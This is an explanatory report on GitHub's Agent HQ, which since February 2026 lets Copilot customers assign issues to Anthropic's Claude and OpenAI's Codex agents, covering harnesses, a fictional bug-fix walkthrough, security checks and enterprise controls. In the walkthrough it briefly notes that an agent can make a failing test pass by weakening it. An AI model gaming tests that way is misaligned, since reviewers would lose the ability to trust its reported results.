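# Why GitHub opened Agent HQ to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in February 2026

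## What GitHub launched in February 2026

On 4 February 2026 GitHub, where many of the world's programmers store and review their code, began letting some paying customers assign programming work to two AI systems from other companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, already sold its own AI system, Copilot, for the same kind of work. These customers could now use Claude and Codex from the same menus as Copilot and under the same subscription.

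GitHub first opened Claude and Codex to customers on Copilot Pro+, a plan for individuals, and Copilot Enterprise, a plan for large organisations. They could use both on github.com, in the GitHub Mobile app and in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. They didn't need a separate subscription from Anthropic or OpenAI, because each run on a task used part of the allowance included in their Copilot plan. The release was a "public preview", so customers could use it for real work, but GitHub could still change the product and its price. Claude and Codex were off by default. Individuals had to turn on each one and choose which of their projects it could access. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator had to allow each one for the enterprise as a whole and again for the organisation within it.

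### GitHub and its owner

GitHub is built on Git, a free program that tracks successive versions of files. A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes, and GitHub's basic service is to keep repositories online so that many people can work on them. GitHub advises newcomers to plan their work by creating issues and to review proposed changes through pull requests. An issue is a written task or bug report, such as a report that the search box fails on accented letters. A programmer who takes on an issue edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which shows colleagues exactly which lines would change. They comment, the programmer revises, and eventually somebody merges the change into the project or rejects it.

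A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps. It reads the issue, finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Older AI tools suggested the next line or answered a question, and the programmer did the rest. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) lists adding features, fixing bugs and improving tests as typical jobs. On GitHub, the customer assigns an issue to an agent much as they would to a colleague, and gets back a draft pull request.

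Microsoft completed its $7.5 billion purchase of GitHub on 26 October 2018. Microsoft (2018) promised then that GitHub would operate independently and remain an open platform, and gave it its own chief executive. GitHub has since become less independent. Thomas Dohmke, chief executive from 2021, announced in August 2025 that he would leave, and Microsoft reportedly had no plan to replace him, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025). GitHub's remaining leaders joined CoreAI, a Microsoft division formed earlier that year to build tools and infrastructure for AI applications. Its head, Jay Parikh, led roughly 10,000 people by that October, according to Sources' *Microsoft's agent platform play*, a newsletter article from the week of GitHub's annual conference.

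GitHub and Microsoft have grown even closer since the launch. At the next conference, in October 2026, Parikh (2026) set out GitHub's plans in *GitHub Universe 2026*. Earlier that month, Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, now also led developer marketing across Microsoft, and that GitHub was about 60% of the way through moving its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The people who made the February launch answered to a Microsoft executive whose job was to rethink how the whole company serves programmers, so the launch should not be seen as GitHub acting independently of Microsoft.

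### Models, harnesses and agents

Announcements in this field often use the same word for an AI model and the agent that runs on it. This makes it easy to miss what was new in February 2026, which depends on the difference between the two.

The Claude agent on GitHub consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained AI, for instance Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which takes in text and puts out text. If a user files an issue saying that an online shop adds sales tax twice, the model can write a plausible correction, but on its own it can't open the shop's code to find where the tax is calculated, or run the corrected version to see whether it works. The harness is the ordinary software that supplies those abilities. It gives the model instructions and a list of tools (search the files, edit one, run the tests). It then carries out each tool request the model writes and returns the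 result as text, until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

According to GitHub's *Anthropic Claude*, the Claude agent on GitHub uses Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a software kit, for its harness, the software around the model. A customer can change the model and keep the agent. In June 2026 GitHub offered five Claude models for the Claude agent and three OpenAI models for Codex, along with a setting that picks one automatically. The same model can also run in different harnesses. Copilot's chat feature had offered Claude models since late 2024, but in GitHub's own harness, with GitHub's instructions and choice of tools. The February 2026 launch added the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build themselves.

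Microsoft's guide for programmers, *Using third-party agents in VS Code*, makes the same distinction. It recommends Claude or Codex to people who specifically want the provider's agent behaviour, and Visual Studio Code's built-in agent for work that depends mainly on the editor's tools and approval settings. It suggests that readers who are unsure run one small planning prompt through both, then compare the plans, the use of tools and how much control they had.

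GitHub's general term for Claude and Codex in this role is "third-party agents". Its settings pages have "partner agents" instead, for the same thing.

### Copilot, Codex and Claude

All three product names in this story have more than one meaning.

Copilot is the name of both a subscription and an agent. The subscription covers many AI features and comes in several plans, including Pro and Pro+ for individuals and Business and Enterprise for organisations. The agent is GitHub's own competitor to Claude and Codex. GitHub called it the Copilot coding agent in February 2026, and by April was relabelling its usage statistics with a new name, Copilot cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). A programmer can therefore pay for Copilot but assign every task to Claude instead of the Copilot agent.

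Codex was originally a model that OpenAI made by training GPT-3, one of its early language models, further for programming. In 2021 it powered the first public version of Copilot, which suggested code as the programmer typed. Willison (2024), in *Bringing developer choice to Copilot*, recalled that this product came out more than a year before ChatGPT and was the first widely used tool to run on a large language model. OpenAI later reused the name for a coding agent, which GitHub added in 2026. One of the models the agent can use, GPT-5.3-Codex, also has the name. When OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos welcomed the launch, he recalled that the first Codex model had helped to power Copilot, linking the agent to an earlier product that had the same name but did a different job.

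Claude is Anthropic's name for its family of models, which includes Opus and Sonnet, and GitHub also uses the name for the agent. Anthropic has its own coding agent, Claude Code, which programmers can use without GitHub. From here on, "Claude" and "Codex" mean the agents unless otherwise noted.

### From one supplier to several

Copilot ran on OpenAI's models for its first three years. Dohmke announced a wider choice at GitHub Universe, the company's annual conference, on 29 October 2024 (Silicon Republic, *GitHub Copilot brings in AI models from OpenAI rivals*, 2024). Users of Copilot's chat feature would be able to switch to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro or two newer OpenAI models. He argued in GitHub's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot* that different models had become good at different programming tasks, and that an open platform should let each developer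 choose. Organisations could still decide which models their staff used. Customers could change the model, but they were still using GitHub's own product.

A year later GitHub extended the idea to whole agents. It announced Agent HQ on 28 October 2025 at the next Universe conference, and Futurum's *GitHub Boldly Maps Out The Agentic Development Universe* counted it as the central announcement. Agent HQ is better understood as a plan than as a single product. GitHub would run agents from many companies and let customers direct them from the places where they already worked. GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025) named five suppliers whose agents would arrive "over the coming months" as part of a paid Copilot subscription: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (which makes the coding agent Jules), Cognition (the start-up behind the agent Devin) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company).

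Only one of the five, OpenAI, had anything for customers to try straight away. That same week, Codex became available in VS Code Insiders, the test version of the editor, but only to Copilot Pro+ subscribers.

On 4 February 2026, after a fourteen-week wait, GitHub brought Codex out of the test editor and onto GitHub itself, and added Claude. In the launch post, *Pick your agent*, chief product officer Mario Rodriguez wrote that GitHub was working with Google, Cognition and xAI, this time without giving a date, and that more subscribers would soon get access. On 26 February GitHub extended Claude and Codex to Copilot Pro and Copilot Business, the plans below the two that had gone first, again without requiring another subscription. GitHub's June 2026 documentation gave a choice of models for Claude and Codex but not for agents from the other three companies, and still described third-party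 agents as a preview.

### Why the launch needs explaining

GitHub's menu for assigning an issue lists Claude and Codex beside Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent. A customer can assign one issue to all three and compare the results, so Copilot has to compete for each task. It is not obvious how GitHub gains by offering its customers two competitors to an agent it sells.

Anthropic and OpenAI were already GitHub's suppliers as well as its rivals when the launch came. Anthropic had been supplying models to Copilot for over a year, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that "GitHub is where that billion to ten billion happened", meaning that Copilot's early success persuaded him to invest far more than the first $1 billion. Customers who choose either company's models within Copilot are still using Copilot, but the companies' agents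 compete directly with Copilot's own, and both companies can hope that programmers who get used to Claude or Codex on GitHub will prefer it elsewhere too. GitHub still collects the subscription whichever agent does the job, which partly explains why it would admit competitors.

There are three compatible explanations for the launch. GitHub says programmers lose time and context when they move between separate AI tools, so they and their employers benefit from running and supervising every agent where the code already is. Anthropic and OpenAI say it lets them reach developers where they already work, which for OpenAI means putting Codex in front of millions more of them. Outside observers see GitHub defending its position. TechRadar's *GitHub integrates Claude and Codex AI coding agents directly into GitHub* attributed the move to a hope of attracting and keeping users who want more flexibility.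 When GitHub announced Agent HQ, the publication Sources warned that developers could eventually take their work and data elsewhere if GitHub failed to become the link between agents and code.

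## What happens when a task is given to Claude or Codex on GitHub

Suppose the online shop with the sales tax bug keeps its code on GitHub and pays for Copilot Business. Sales tax is 10%, so a $50 order should come to $55, but customers are paying $60.50. A colleague files an issue with these figures. Maya, who maintains the checkout code, decides to assign the issue to Copilot, Claude and Codex at the same time. Maya, her shop and the three fixes described here are fictional, but the steps come from GitHub's instructions.

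### Turning the agents on

Claude and Codex are off by default, so an administrator at Maya's shop has to allow them in the company's Copilot policies. The repository's owner, here the shop's organisation account, also has to turn them on, as GitHub said when it updated the two agents in April 2026.

Turning on an agent installs a GitHub App, which gives the agent its own name and permissions on GitHub, so it doesn't need to use an employee's account. Claude's app is named "anthropic code agent", and Codex's is named "openai code agent". According to GitHub's documentation, neither appears in the account's list of installed apps, although the audit log shows what they do. An administrator who checked only the list could wrongly conclude that neither agent had access to the code.

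### From one issue to three pull requests

Maya opens the issue and selects Copilot, Claude and Codex in the Assignees menu, where she would otherwise pick a colleague. According to GitHub's launch instructions, all three then start work without any further action from her. She could also have started them without an issue by typing a request in the repository's Agents tab, the mobile app or VS Code.

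Each agent runs in its own session on GitHub's servers, using GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated jobs, so Maya can turn her computer off. The agents can read the repository's code and history, its issues and pull requests, and any instructions the team has written for agents, such as a rule to run every test before finishing. Claude and Codex also have access to Copilot Memory, a store of facts about a project that agents can use in later sessions (GitHub, 2026). For example, if Copilot noted in an earlier session that the shop stores prices in cents, Claude could use that note to avoid a mistake.

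In the Claude session, Anthropic's harness sends an Anthropic model the text of the issue and a list of tools. The model first replies with a call to search the code for "tax". The harness runs the search and returns two functions, one that calculates the price on each product page and one that totals the order at checkout. Both add 10%. The model reads the two files through the harness, then writes an edit that deletes the tax from the checkout function. The harness makes the edit and runs the tests. One fails because it checks for a total of $60.50, a wrong figure that the person who wrote the test had copied down. The model changes the figure to $55, the tests pass, and GitHub's automatic security checks begin.

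Maya can follow all of this in the session log, live or afterwards. She would want to know about the changed test, because an agent can also make a failing test pass by weakening it. GitHub's *About agent management* lists two ways to step in while a session is running. Maya can send the agent a message without stopping the run, for instance to keep it away from the refund code. She can also open the session in VS Code or Copilot's command-line program and continue the work on her own machine.

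When the agents finish, Maya has three draft pull requests to review. Copilot and Claude have taken the tax out of the checkout function, and Codex has taken it out of the product page. A $50 order now costs $55 with any of the three, but Codex's version shows $50 on the product page and the other two show $55. The issue didn't specify which price customers should see first. American shops usually show prices before tax, so Maya prefers Codex's version.

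She notices that no test covers tax-exempt goods. She asks for one in a comment on Codex's pull request, beginning the comment with @codex, and Codex adds the test to the same pull request. A comment beginning with @claude would work the same way on Claude's pull request. She could also have assigned Codex's pull request to Claude, because GitHub lets customers assign an open pull request to any of the agents.

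Maya merges Codex's pull request and closes the other two. If she also merged Claude's, Git might combine the changes without reporting a conflict, because the two agents removed the tax from different functions. The shop would then charge no tax, and only the test that expects $55 would catch the mistake.

### Which company supplies which part

Anthropic supplies the harness and the model for a Claude session, and OpenAI supplies both for a Codex session. GitHub supplies the machine that runs the session, access to the repository, the shared memory and instructions, the log and the security checks. It also arranges hosting for the models. The harness and the model usually run on different computers, so the harness sends a request over the network each time it needs the model's next step. For Claude and Codex on GitHub, those requests go through the customer's Copilot subscription.

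Anthropic shapes how the Claude agent approaches a task through the instructions and tools in its harness. The customer decides which repositories the agent can reach, and GitHub decides which Anthropic models it offers with the agent. This division of control matters whenever GitHub changes its model list or moves its agents to new servers, both of which it did later in 2026.

### Choosing a model within an agent

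When Maya starts the three tasks, she can also choose a model for each agent. GitHub's own agent had this option first. GitHub's *Model picker for Copilot coding agent for Copilot Pro and Pro+ subscribers* (2025) announced it on 8 December 2025, with a choice of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A fourth setting, Auto, let GitHub pick a model based on what was available.

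On 14 April 2026, GitHub began letting users choose which model the Claude and Codex agents use. The Claude agent could use Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6. Codex could use GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4. By June, GitHub had added Claude Opus 4.7 to the Claude agent's options, replaced GPT-5.2-Codex with GPT-5.4 nano in Codex's, and added an Auto option to both. Neither agent can use the other company's models, but Copilot's own agent offers models from both.

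This overlap can help show whether a difference in results comes from the model or the harness. To compare the harnesses, Maya could give the same task to Copilot's agent and the Claude agent, using the same Claude model in both. A single run of each would prove little, because the same agent can produce different code each time it attempts a task.

The June lists are already out of date. On 1 September GitHub (2026) withdrew four of the five Claude models from most of Copilot, keeping Sonnet 4.6 only for individuals on annual plans. Two days later GitHub (2026) announced that it would withdraw the fifth, Opus 4.7, on 2 October. On 19 October GitHub (2026) withdrew GPT-5.4, one of the three models for Codex. GitHub suggested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol among the replacements. Its notices name Copilot's chat and editing features but not the Claude and Codex agents, so they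 don't establish which models those agents use now. A customer who found the Claude agent poor at database work in June, for example, would need to test it again, because the agent has the same name but GitHub has retired the models it ran on.

### Automatic security checks

GitHub scans the code that Claude or Codex writes and tries to fix any security problems it finds before finalising the pull request. Its documentation lists three checks, none of which requires a licence for Advanced Security, GitHub's paid security product.

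- CodeQL, GitHub's tool for analysing code, looks for weaknesses in the code itself. It can report, for example, that text from the shop's search box ends up inside a database command, where an attacker could use it to read other customers' orders.
- Secret scanning looks for API keys, tokens and other credentials that an agent has written into the code, where anyone who can read the repository could copy them.
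- The dependency check covers outside software packages that the agent has added. If Codex adds a package that calculates tax rates, GitHub looks it up in the GitHub Advisory Database, its catalogue of malicious packages and known vulnerabilities.

These checks miss a good deal. GitHub promises only that it "attempts to resolve" the problems it finds, so some may be left for the reviewer. The dependency check looks for malware and for vulnerabilities rated High or Critical on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10 on which High starts at 7. It doesn't catch medium-rated flaws or flaws nobody has reported yet, and it doesn't cover packages that were in the project before the agent started.

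The scanners also have gaps. CodeQL doesn't support every programming language. A later update, listed alongside GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*, added a scan for languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't cover. Another update extended push protection, which blocks secrets as programmers upload code, to secrets without predefined formats. An ordinary password has no such format, so it is harder to recognise than an API key that always starts with the same letters. The June documentation doesn't list either improvement among the checks on agents' code.

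None of the three checks verifies that the tax is right. A version of the shop that charged no tax could pass them all, because missing tax is not a security flaw. Maya has to rely on the project's tests and her own reading of the code to catch that kind of error.

### Cloud, local and background sessions

Claude and Codex can also work on a programmer's own computer, through VS Code. At the February launch, GitHub described three kinds of session in the editor. A cloud session ran on GitHub's servers and ended in a pull request, like the ones Maya started from the issue. A local session ran on the programmer's machine while the programmer watched and replied. A background session also ran on the programmer's machine, but unattended, and only Copilot offered it. VS Code put every session into one list, whichever agent was doing the work (VS Code, 2026).

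Local sessions also use the supplier's own software kit. If Maya starts Claude locally, VS Code loads Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and shows the conversation in its usual chat window. The agent works on the files as they are on her machine, including edits she hasn't yet uploaded, which a cloud session wouldn't have because it works from a separate copy. Microsoft recommends GitHub's cloud agent for well-defined tasks that don't depend on the programmer's own set-up. The tax bug fits that description, but a fault that appears only with the test database on Maya's laptop would suit a local session better.

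A local session also lets the programmer step in earlier. Visual Studio Code's guide from June 2026 describes three permission modes for Claude. Claude can outline a plan before it starts, ask for approval before making changes, or edit files freely for the programmer to review afterward. Codex needed more preparation, because a local session at that time required both OpenAI's extension for VS Code and a Copilot Pro+ subscription. A cloud session didn't need the extension.

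Microsoft has since rebuilt much of this. Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh describe the main change in *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (2026). VS Code used to run its own harness inside each editor window, so closing the window stopped the agent. In August 2026 Microsoft introduced the Agent Host, a separate program that keeps sessions going after the window closes. Copilot and Claude each keep their own harness inside it, with their own tools and working loop. An adapter translates each harness's activity into a common format, so VS Code can show either agent's progress in the same way. Maya can now close the project while Claude works on her laptop, provided she leaves VS Code itself running. That was the main attraction of a background session, which the current documentation no longer lists as a separate choice.

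The meaning of "Local" in VS Code has also changed. It used to mean work on the programmer's own machine, but in the December 2026 version of VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*, it means the editor's old built-in harness, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. The Copilot, Claude and Codex harnesses can all run on the programmer's machine. Copilot's became the default for new sessions in October. Claude is available unless a company's central settings disable it, but Codex is hidden until the user installs OpenAI's extension or turns on an experimental setting.

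The change to "Cloud" affects the two rival agents more directly. In the June guide, users chose Cloud and then picked Claude or Codex from a second menu. The December guide defines Cloud as the Copilot harness running on managed servers, and its instructions don't include the second menu. If Maya picks a Claude model there, she gets Anthropic's model inside GitHub's harness, the arrangement Copilot already had before February 2026. The guide covers only VS Code, so it isn't evidence that GitHub has removed the Claude and Codex agents from github.com.

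In August GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge Copilot's cloud agent with Copilot Chat on its own site, no earlier than 28 September, and move the agent to a faster system called Sandbox. It would then keep chat data for the life of the customer's account, as it already did with the cloud agent's sessions, instead of for 28 days. The announcement didn't mention Claude or Codex.

VS Code has made Maya's experiment easier to repeat. In October GitHub (2026) introduced a preview feature that runs several models and harnesses on one task and shows the results side by side. The user can ask another model to recommend one attempt or combine ideas from several. By mid-November an agent could launch such a comparison itself and summarise the findings, although GitHub (2026) still called that experimental.

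### Using Claude Code or Codex without Copilot

Maya doesn't need Copilot to use either company's agent on the shop's code. She could install the Claude Code extension in VS Code and open her copy of the repository. She would need a paid Claude subscription or an account on Anthropic's developer console, unless she gets Claude through another provider such as Amazon Bedrock. The extension lets her edit Claude's plan before accepting it, point Claude to particular lines of a file, and keep several conversations open at once. It suits a programmer who wants to work through a problem with the agent rather than assign an issue on GitHub and come back to a finished draft.

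OpenAI has its own connection between Codex and GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, commenting "@codex review" requests a code review, and "@codex security review" requests one focused on security. A team can also turn on automatic reviews of pull requests and write its own review rules in an AGENTS.md file. Maya could use this to check a fix that Claude or a colleague had written. GitHub's third-party agent is also called with @codex, so a team that has both needs to know which service a comment will reach and whose account will be charged.

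If Maya went directly to the company that makes the agent, she could use its own review service or editor extension without waiting for GitHub to support it. But she would lose much of what made the three-way test simple, because the direct products don't put Claude and Codex beside Copilot in GitHub's Assignees menu or run both under one subscription. If she used Claude Code on her laptop, she would have to give it the issue and make sure the finished code reached GitHub as a pull request. GitHub documents its automatic checks for agents that run under Copilot, so the shop would have to set up its own scanning for code from elsewhere. The supplier's terms on usage limits and data handling would replace Copilot's.

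In VS Code, Maya can now use the Claude harness by signing in through Copilot or with her own Anthropic key. VS Code lists the models from each source separately, and she can switch between the two sources mid-session. The model she picks determines who bills her for the next step. The experimental version of Codex offers a similar choice, and a free ChatGPT account is enough to start. A programmer can therefore use Anthropic's or OpenAI's harness in Microsoft's editor without paying for Copilot. GitHub's server-side version is still better when the work should start from an issue, continue while the programmer's computer is off, and come back as a pull request that GitHub has already scanned.

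## GitHub's case: one place to run and govern every agent

When GitHub announced Agent HQ in October 2025, its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, complained of "incredible power fragmented across different tools and interfaces". Programmers who used several agents had to pay for several subscriptions, supervise each agent separately and explain the same project repeatedly. To address this, GitHub introduced "mission control", a common interface on its website, on phones, in VS Code and at the command line, where programmers could assign work to any agent and follow its progress.

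Mario Rodriguez made a similar case when Claude and Codex arrived in February 2026. He began his post for GitHub with "Context switching equals friction in software development." He argued that programmers would no longer have to copy context between tools, documents and threads, because the discussion and proposed changes would stay with the repository. For example, if Maya had settled her decision to show prices before tax with an agent in a separate chat window, a colleague who wondered about it a year later might find only the changed code. On GitHub, the colleague can find the issue, the three competing fixes and Maya's comments.

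Two other executives described a larger ambition to Alex Heath of Sources in October 2025. Jared Palmer, a senior vice president who had joined Microsoft ten days before the interview, said GitHub had to become "the platform for not just people, but also agents". He wanted it to remain the home of software development whichever AI tools people chose, and thought this required an "arms-wide-open ecosystem". Jay Parikh expected people to spend more time specifying what software should do and leave the coding to agents. He wanted this to happen on GitHub. Palmer openly acknowledged that admitting rivals served GitHub's own interests, a motive that outside sceptics also emphasise.

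By October 2026 Parikh was presenting GitHub as "the most comprehensive, end-to-end software delivery system in the world". That pitch was broader than hosting other companies' agents, but supervision was still part of it. LeMagIT's *GitHub Copilot s'insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026) reported that GitHub was catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI while betting on its ability to supervise agents and give them proven tools.

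### The argument, step by step

Together, the executives' statements make an argument with four steps. Each rests on an assumption that could turn out to be wrong.

1. Programmers will use several agents. Rodriguez suggested asking one to check how a change affects the rest of the system, another to look for unusual cases that might break it, and a third to propose the smallest safe fix. This assumes that agents will keep differing in useful ways and that programmers will want to choose between them. GitHub has since launched Copilot Fusion, which picks a model or a mix of models for each step of a task, as Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported. If Fusion works well, some customers may be content to let Copilot choose.

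2. Agents need code, tasks and a way to get their work reviewed. Maya's three agents could not have fixed the tax bug without the issue and the checkout code. The assumption is that most of what an agent needs to know is in those places. In many companies, part of it is in chat and planning tools, and GitHub's October 2025 announcement included connections to Slack and Linear for this kind of information.

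3. The code, tasks and reviews are already on GitHub. It had 180 million developers in October 2025, and a year later agents were starting 40% of pull requests, according to Constantin. This assumes that customers will stay. For a company that keeps its code on GitLab, a rival service, the same reasoning favours GitLab, which sells its own system for coordinating agents, described in Futurum Group's *GitLab's Salvo in the Agent Control Plane Race*. GitHub's former chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, now has a competing service too, built around agents, as Kelly (2026), in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke's startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*, reported.

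4. GitHub should therefore host every agent and compete on how well it coordinates them. This assumes that hosting an agent is better than giving an outside agent access to the code. It also assumes that GitHub can carry the load. Daigle acknowledged the strain in RedMonk's *An Interview with Kyle Daigle at Microsoft BUILD 2026* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored. He said GitHub had been working on reliability since about the previous October and had needed many more processors. When one service runs all of a company's agents, an outage can stop all of them at once.

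The weakest step in GitHub's argument is the one from "the code is on GitHub" to "the agents should run on GitHub." Daigle himself told Sources that developers should be able to use their GitHub context in tools that run elsewhere. Claude Code on Maya's laptop is one such tool, and her colleagues could review its work on GitHub as usual.

GitHub's best reason for hosting the agents is that it can then limit what they do. Rodriguez told the technology publication VentureBeat that GitHub was giving other companies' agents the same security controls as its own. Each agent gets a tightly restricted access token and can save changes only to designated branches, which are lines of work kept separate from the main code. A firewall limits its access to outside networks. By contrast, VentureBeat noted, programmers who connect a standalone agent typically give it broad permissions across whole repositories.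 A company that connected three agents directly would have to check permissions and keep records separately for each one.

Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, judged Agent HQ the best platform for GitHub customers who use coding agents, partly because it is GitHub's native system and comes with a paid Copilot subscription. That supports GitHub's case to its existing customers but doesn't give a company on GitLab a reason to move.

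### The control plane

GitHub's main offer to large companies is the control plane, its name for the settings administrators use to decide which agents may run and the records of what those agents did. GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* (2025) introduced it on the day of the Agent HQ announcement, for administrators who have to make AI available to their teams while keeping the business safe. It became generally available on 26 February 2026.

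Suppose a retail group owns Maya's shop, and Daniel administers the group's GitHub enterprise account. The account contains two organisations, one with the shop's repositories and the other with the repositories for the group's payment system. Daniel wants agents to work on the shop but not on payments.

Daniel starts with Copilot's own agent. According to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*, he can allow it everywhere, block it everywhere or allow it only in selected organisations, and the organisations can't override his choice. He allows it in the shop. Claude and Codex have separate policies, so blocking Copilot's agent doesn't block them. Daniel allows both for the enterprise, the shop's administrator turns them on, and the payments administrator leaves them off.

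As a shortcut, Daniel could allow Copilot's agent in every organisation labelled "low risk" instead of picking organisations by name. But GitHub checks the label only once, when he saves the setting. If he later relabels the shop as high risk, the agent stays on there.

Daniel also controls which models people can use. In November 2026 GitHub added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot but left it off for Business and Enterprise customers until an administrator turns it on. The model comes with data retention by default, so he might want to consult the group's lawyers before enabling it. To leave such decisions to a specialist team, he can give its members access to the control plane without making them owners of the enterprise account. GitHub announced that option in *Delegate AI controls management to members of your enterprise* (2025).

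#### What Daniel can see

When Maya assigns the tax bug to Copilot, Claude and Codex, all three sessions appear on Daniel's AI controls page. The February release let administrators search sessions by agent, including third-party agents, and removed the list's limit of 1,000 records, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026). A week later, GitHub added searches by repository, by the person who started the session, and by status, according to its *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026). Searching by status lets Daniel look for sessions that failed or are waiting for a reply.

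The list covers only the last 24 hours. For older work, Daniel needs the audit log, which keeps agents' activity for 180 days. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes the main fields. The entry for Codex's fix would give the action (opening a pull request), mark the actor as an AI agent, identify the session and name Maya as the person who started it. If the shop later charged a customer the wrong tax, Daniel could trace the change to both Codex and Maya. He would have to read the pull request to find out why she preferred Codex's version.

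GitHub also reports how much people use Copilot and its features. Until October 2026, the reports grouped many of a company's own additions under "other" or "custom". GitHub then began to list these additions by name and raised the number of entries in each list from five to 25 (*Custom skills, agents, and MCP servers in usage metrics API*, 2026). Daniel can now see from the reports whether anyone uses the custom refund-testing agent that the shop's programmers built, but not whether its tests are any good.

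Daniel has less control over the outside tools that agents use when they run on GitHub's servers. Many agents connect to such tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a company can keep a list of approved connections. According to GitHub, these lists apply in code editors and in Copilot's command-line program, but not to cloud agents. Copilot's cloud agent gets its connections from each repository's settings or from a custom agent's profile, so Daniel's list won't stop someone from connecting the shop's customer database to it in a repository's settings.

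### Agents on a programmer's own computer

Daniel's policies for Claude and Codex apply only on GitHub's website. If Maya also has access to the payments code and keeps a copy on her laptop, she can open it in VS Code and start a local Claude session, even though the payments organisation has never turned Claude on.

GitHub has some control over agents in VS Code, so its documentation slightly overstates the case when it describes them as "not managed through GitHub at all". The same document lists a policy for agent mode in the editor's chat and describes a settings file with which a company can restrict the plugins people install and stop them from letting agents run commands without asking. VS Code's central settings can also disable Claude. Daniel can therefore restrict local agents, but he has to do it separately. A company that only blocked Claude on GitHub would still have programmers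 using it locally.

The audit log has a similar gap. It covers agents' activity on the GitHub website but not the prompts people send to Copilot locally, according to GitHub's guide to reviewing the logs. When GitHub released the control plane in February, it promised fuller coverage of VS Code and the command line. In July, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls from VS Code and other editors. Companies can send this feed to their own monitoring systems.

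According to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*, the feed is available only to companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts or use GitHub's service for keeping data in a particular region. Daniel can also have Copilot's programs send data through OpenTelemetry, a free standard for monitoring software. By default, this data leaves out people's names, prompts and the agents' responses, and he has to turn on each kind of detail he wants. GitHub warns that the extra detail can contain source code and file contents.

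Maya could also use her own model key. VS Code has not required a GitHub sign-in for this since an update in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Times' *VS Code Agents Hit Stable* (2026). GitHub's feed consists of requests to the Copilot service, so a session on her own key would probably not appear in it. Daniel would instead have to control what she can install on the laptop or who can download the payments code.

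Microsoft has also built a second control plane, Agent 365, for every kind of agent a company uses. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 50 million registered agents six months after Agent 365 launched in May. In November 2025, Directions on Microsoft had found no direct integration between the platform for coding agents and the one for Microsoft's office agents. A year later, GitHub began to let some enterprise customers send Copilot activity, including prompts from VS Code, to Agent 365, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. This would close much of the gap in the records for Daniel, but he would be reading them in another Microsoft product, which weakens GitHub's claim to be the one place for governing agents.

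### Git, pull requests and Actions

Daigle presented Agent HQ as a continuation of GitHub's earlier work. In his account, GitHub had made Git accessible, made code review systematic with pull requests and automated software releases with Actions. Each time, programmers already had ways to do the work, and GitHub gave them a shared way to do it in the same place as their code.

The comparison with Git holds in one important respect, which is that GitHub's original business was hosting a tool somebody else had made. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, wrote Git before GitHub existed. Pull requests are also a good precedent, because they work the same way whoever wrote the code. Maya can compare Codex's fix with Copilot's line by line, as she would with two colleagues' work. Actions comes closest to Agent HQ, because outside programmers can publish automated steps for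 it, and customers run these on GitHub's machines alongside GitHub's own steps.

Agents are harder to standardise than pull requests. A reviewer needs only the changed lines and an explanation, but a programmer who works closely with an agent also depends on how it presents a plan, asks for permission and takes corrections. Anthropic and OpenAI design their own products around those details. VentureBeat warned that Agent HQ might be less polished than a specialised tool, though customers could change suppliers without retraining their programmers. That seems a fair trade-off for Daniel, who has to supervise hundreds of people, but it is less attractive to a programmer who uses Claude all day and has no plans to change.

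The larger difference is ownership. Git is free software, so GitHub could build a business on it without depending on a supplier who might raise the price or withdraw it. Claude and Codex belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell them directly to GitHub's users. GitHub can offer them only as long as those companies find the arrangement worthwhile.

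## What Anthropic and OpenAI said, and what they gain

GitHub's announcement of the February launch included short statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform, said the company was "bringing Claude into GitHub to meet developers where they are". She said Claude could now save changes to a project and comment on pull requests, which would help teams work faster and with more confidence. Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI said his company shared "GitHub's vision of meeting developers wherever they work". He said millions more developers could now use Codex "directly in their primary workspace".

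Embiricos had said most of this when GitHub announced Agent HQ in October 2025. He gave the same account of the first Codex model, used the same phrase about meeting developers, and ended with the same hope of extending Codex "everywhere code gets written". The remark about a primary workspace was new in February. It is striking because OpenAI would presumably like programmers to spend their day in its own Codex products.

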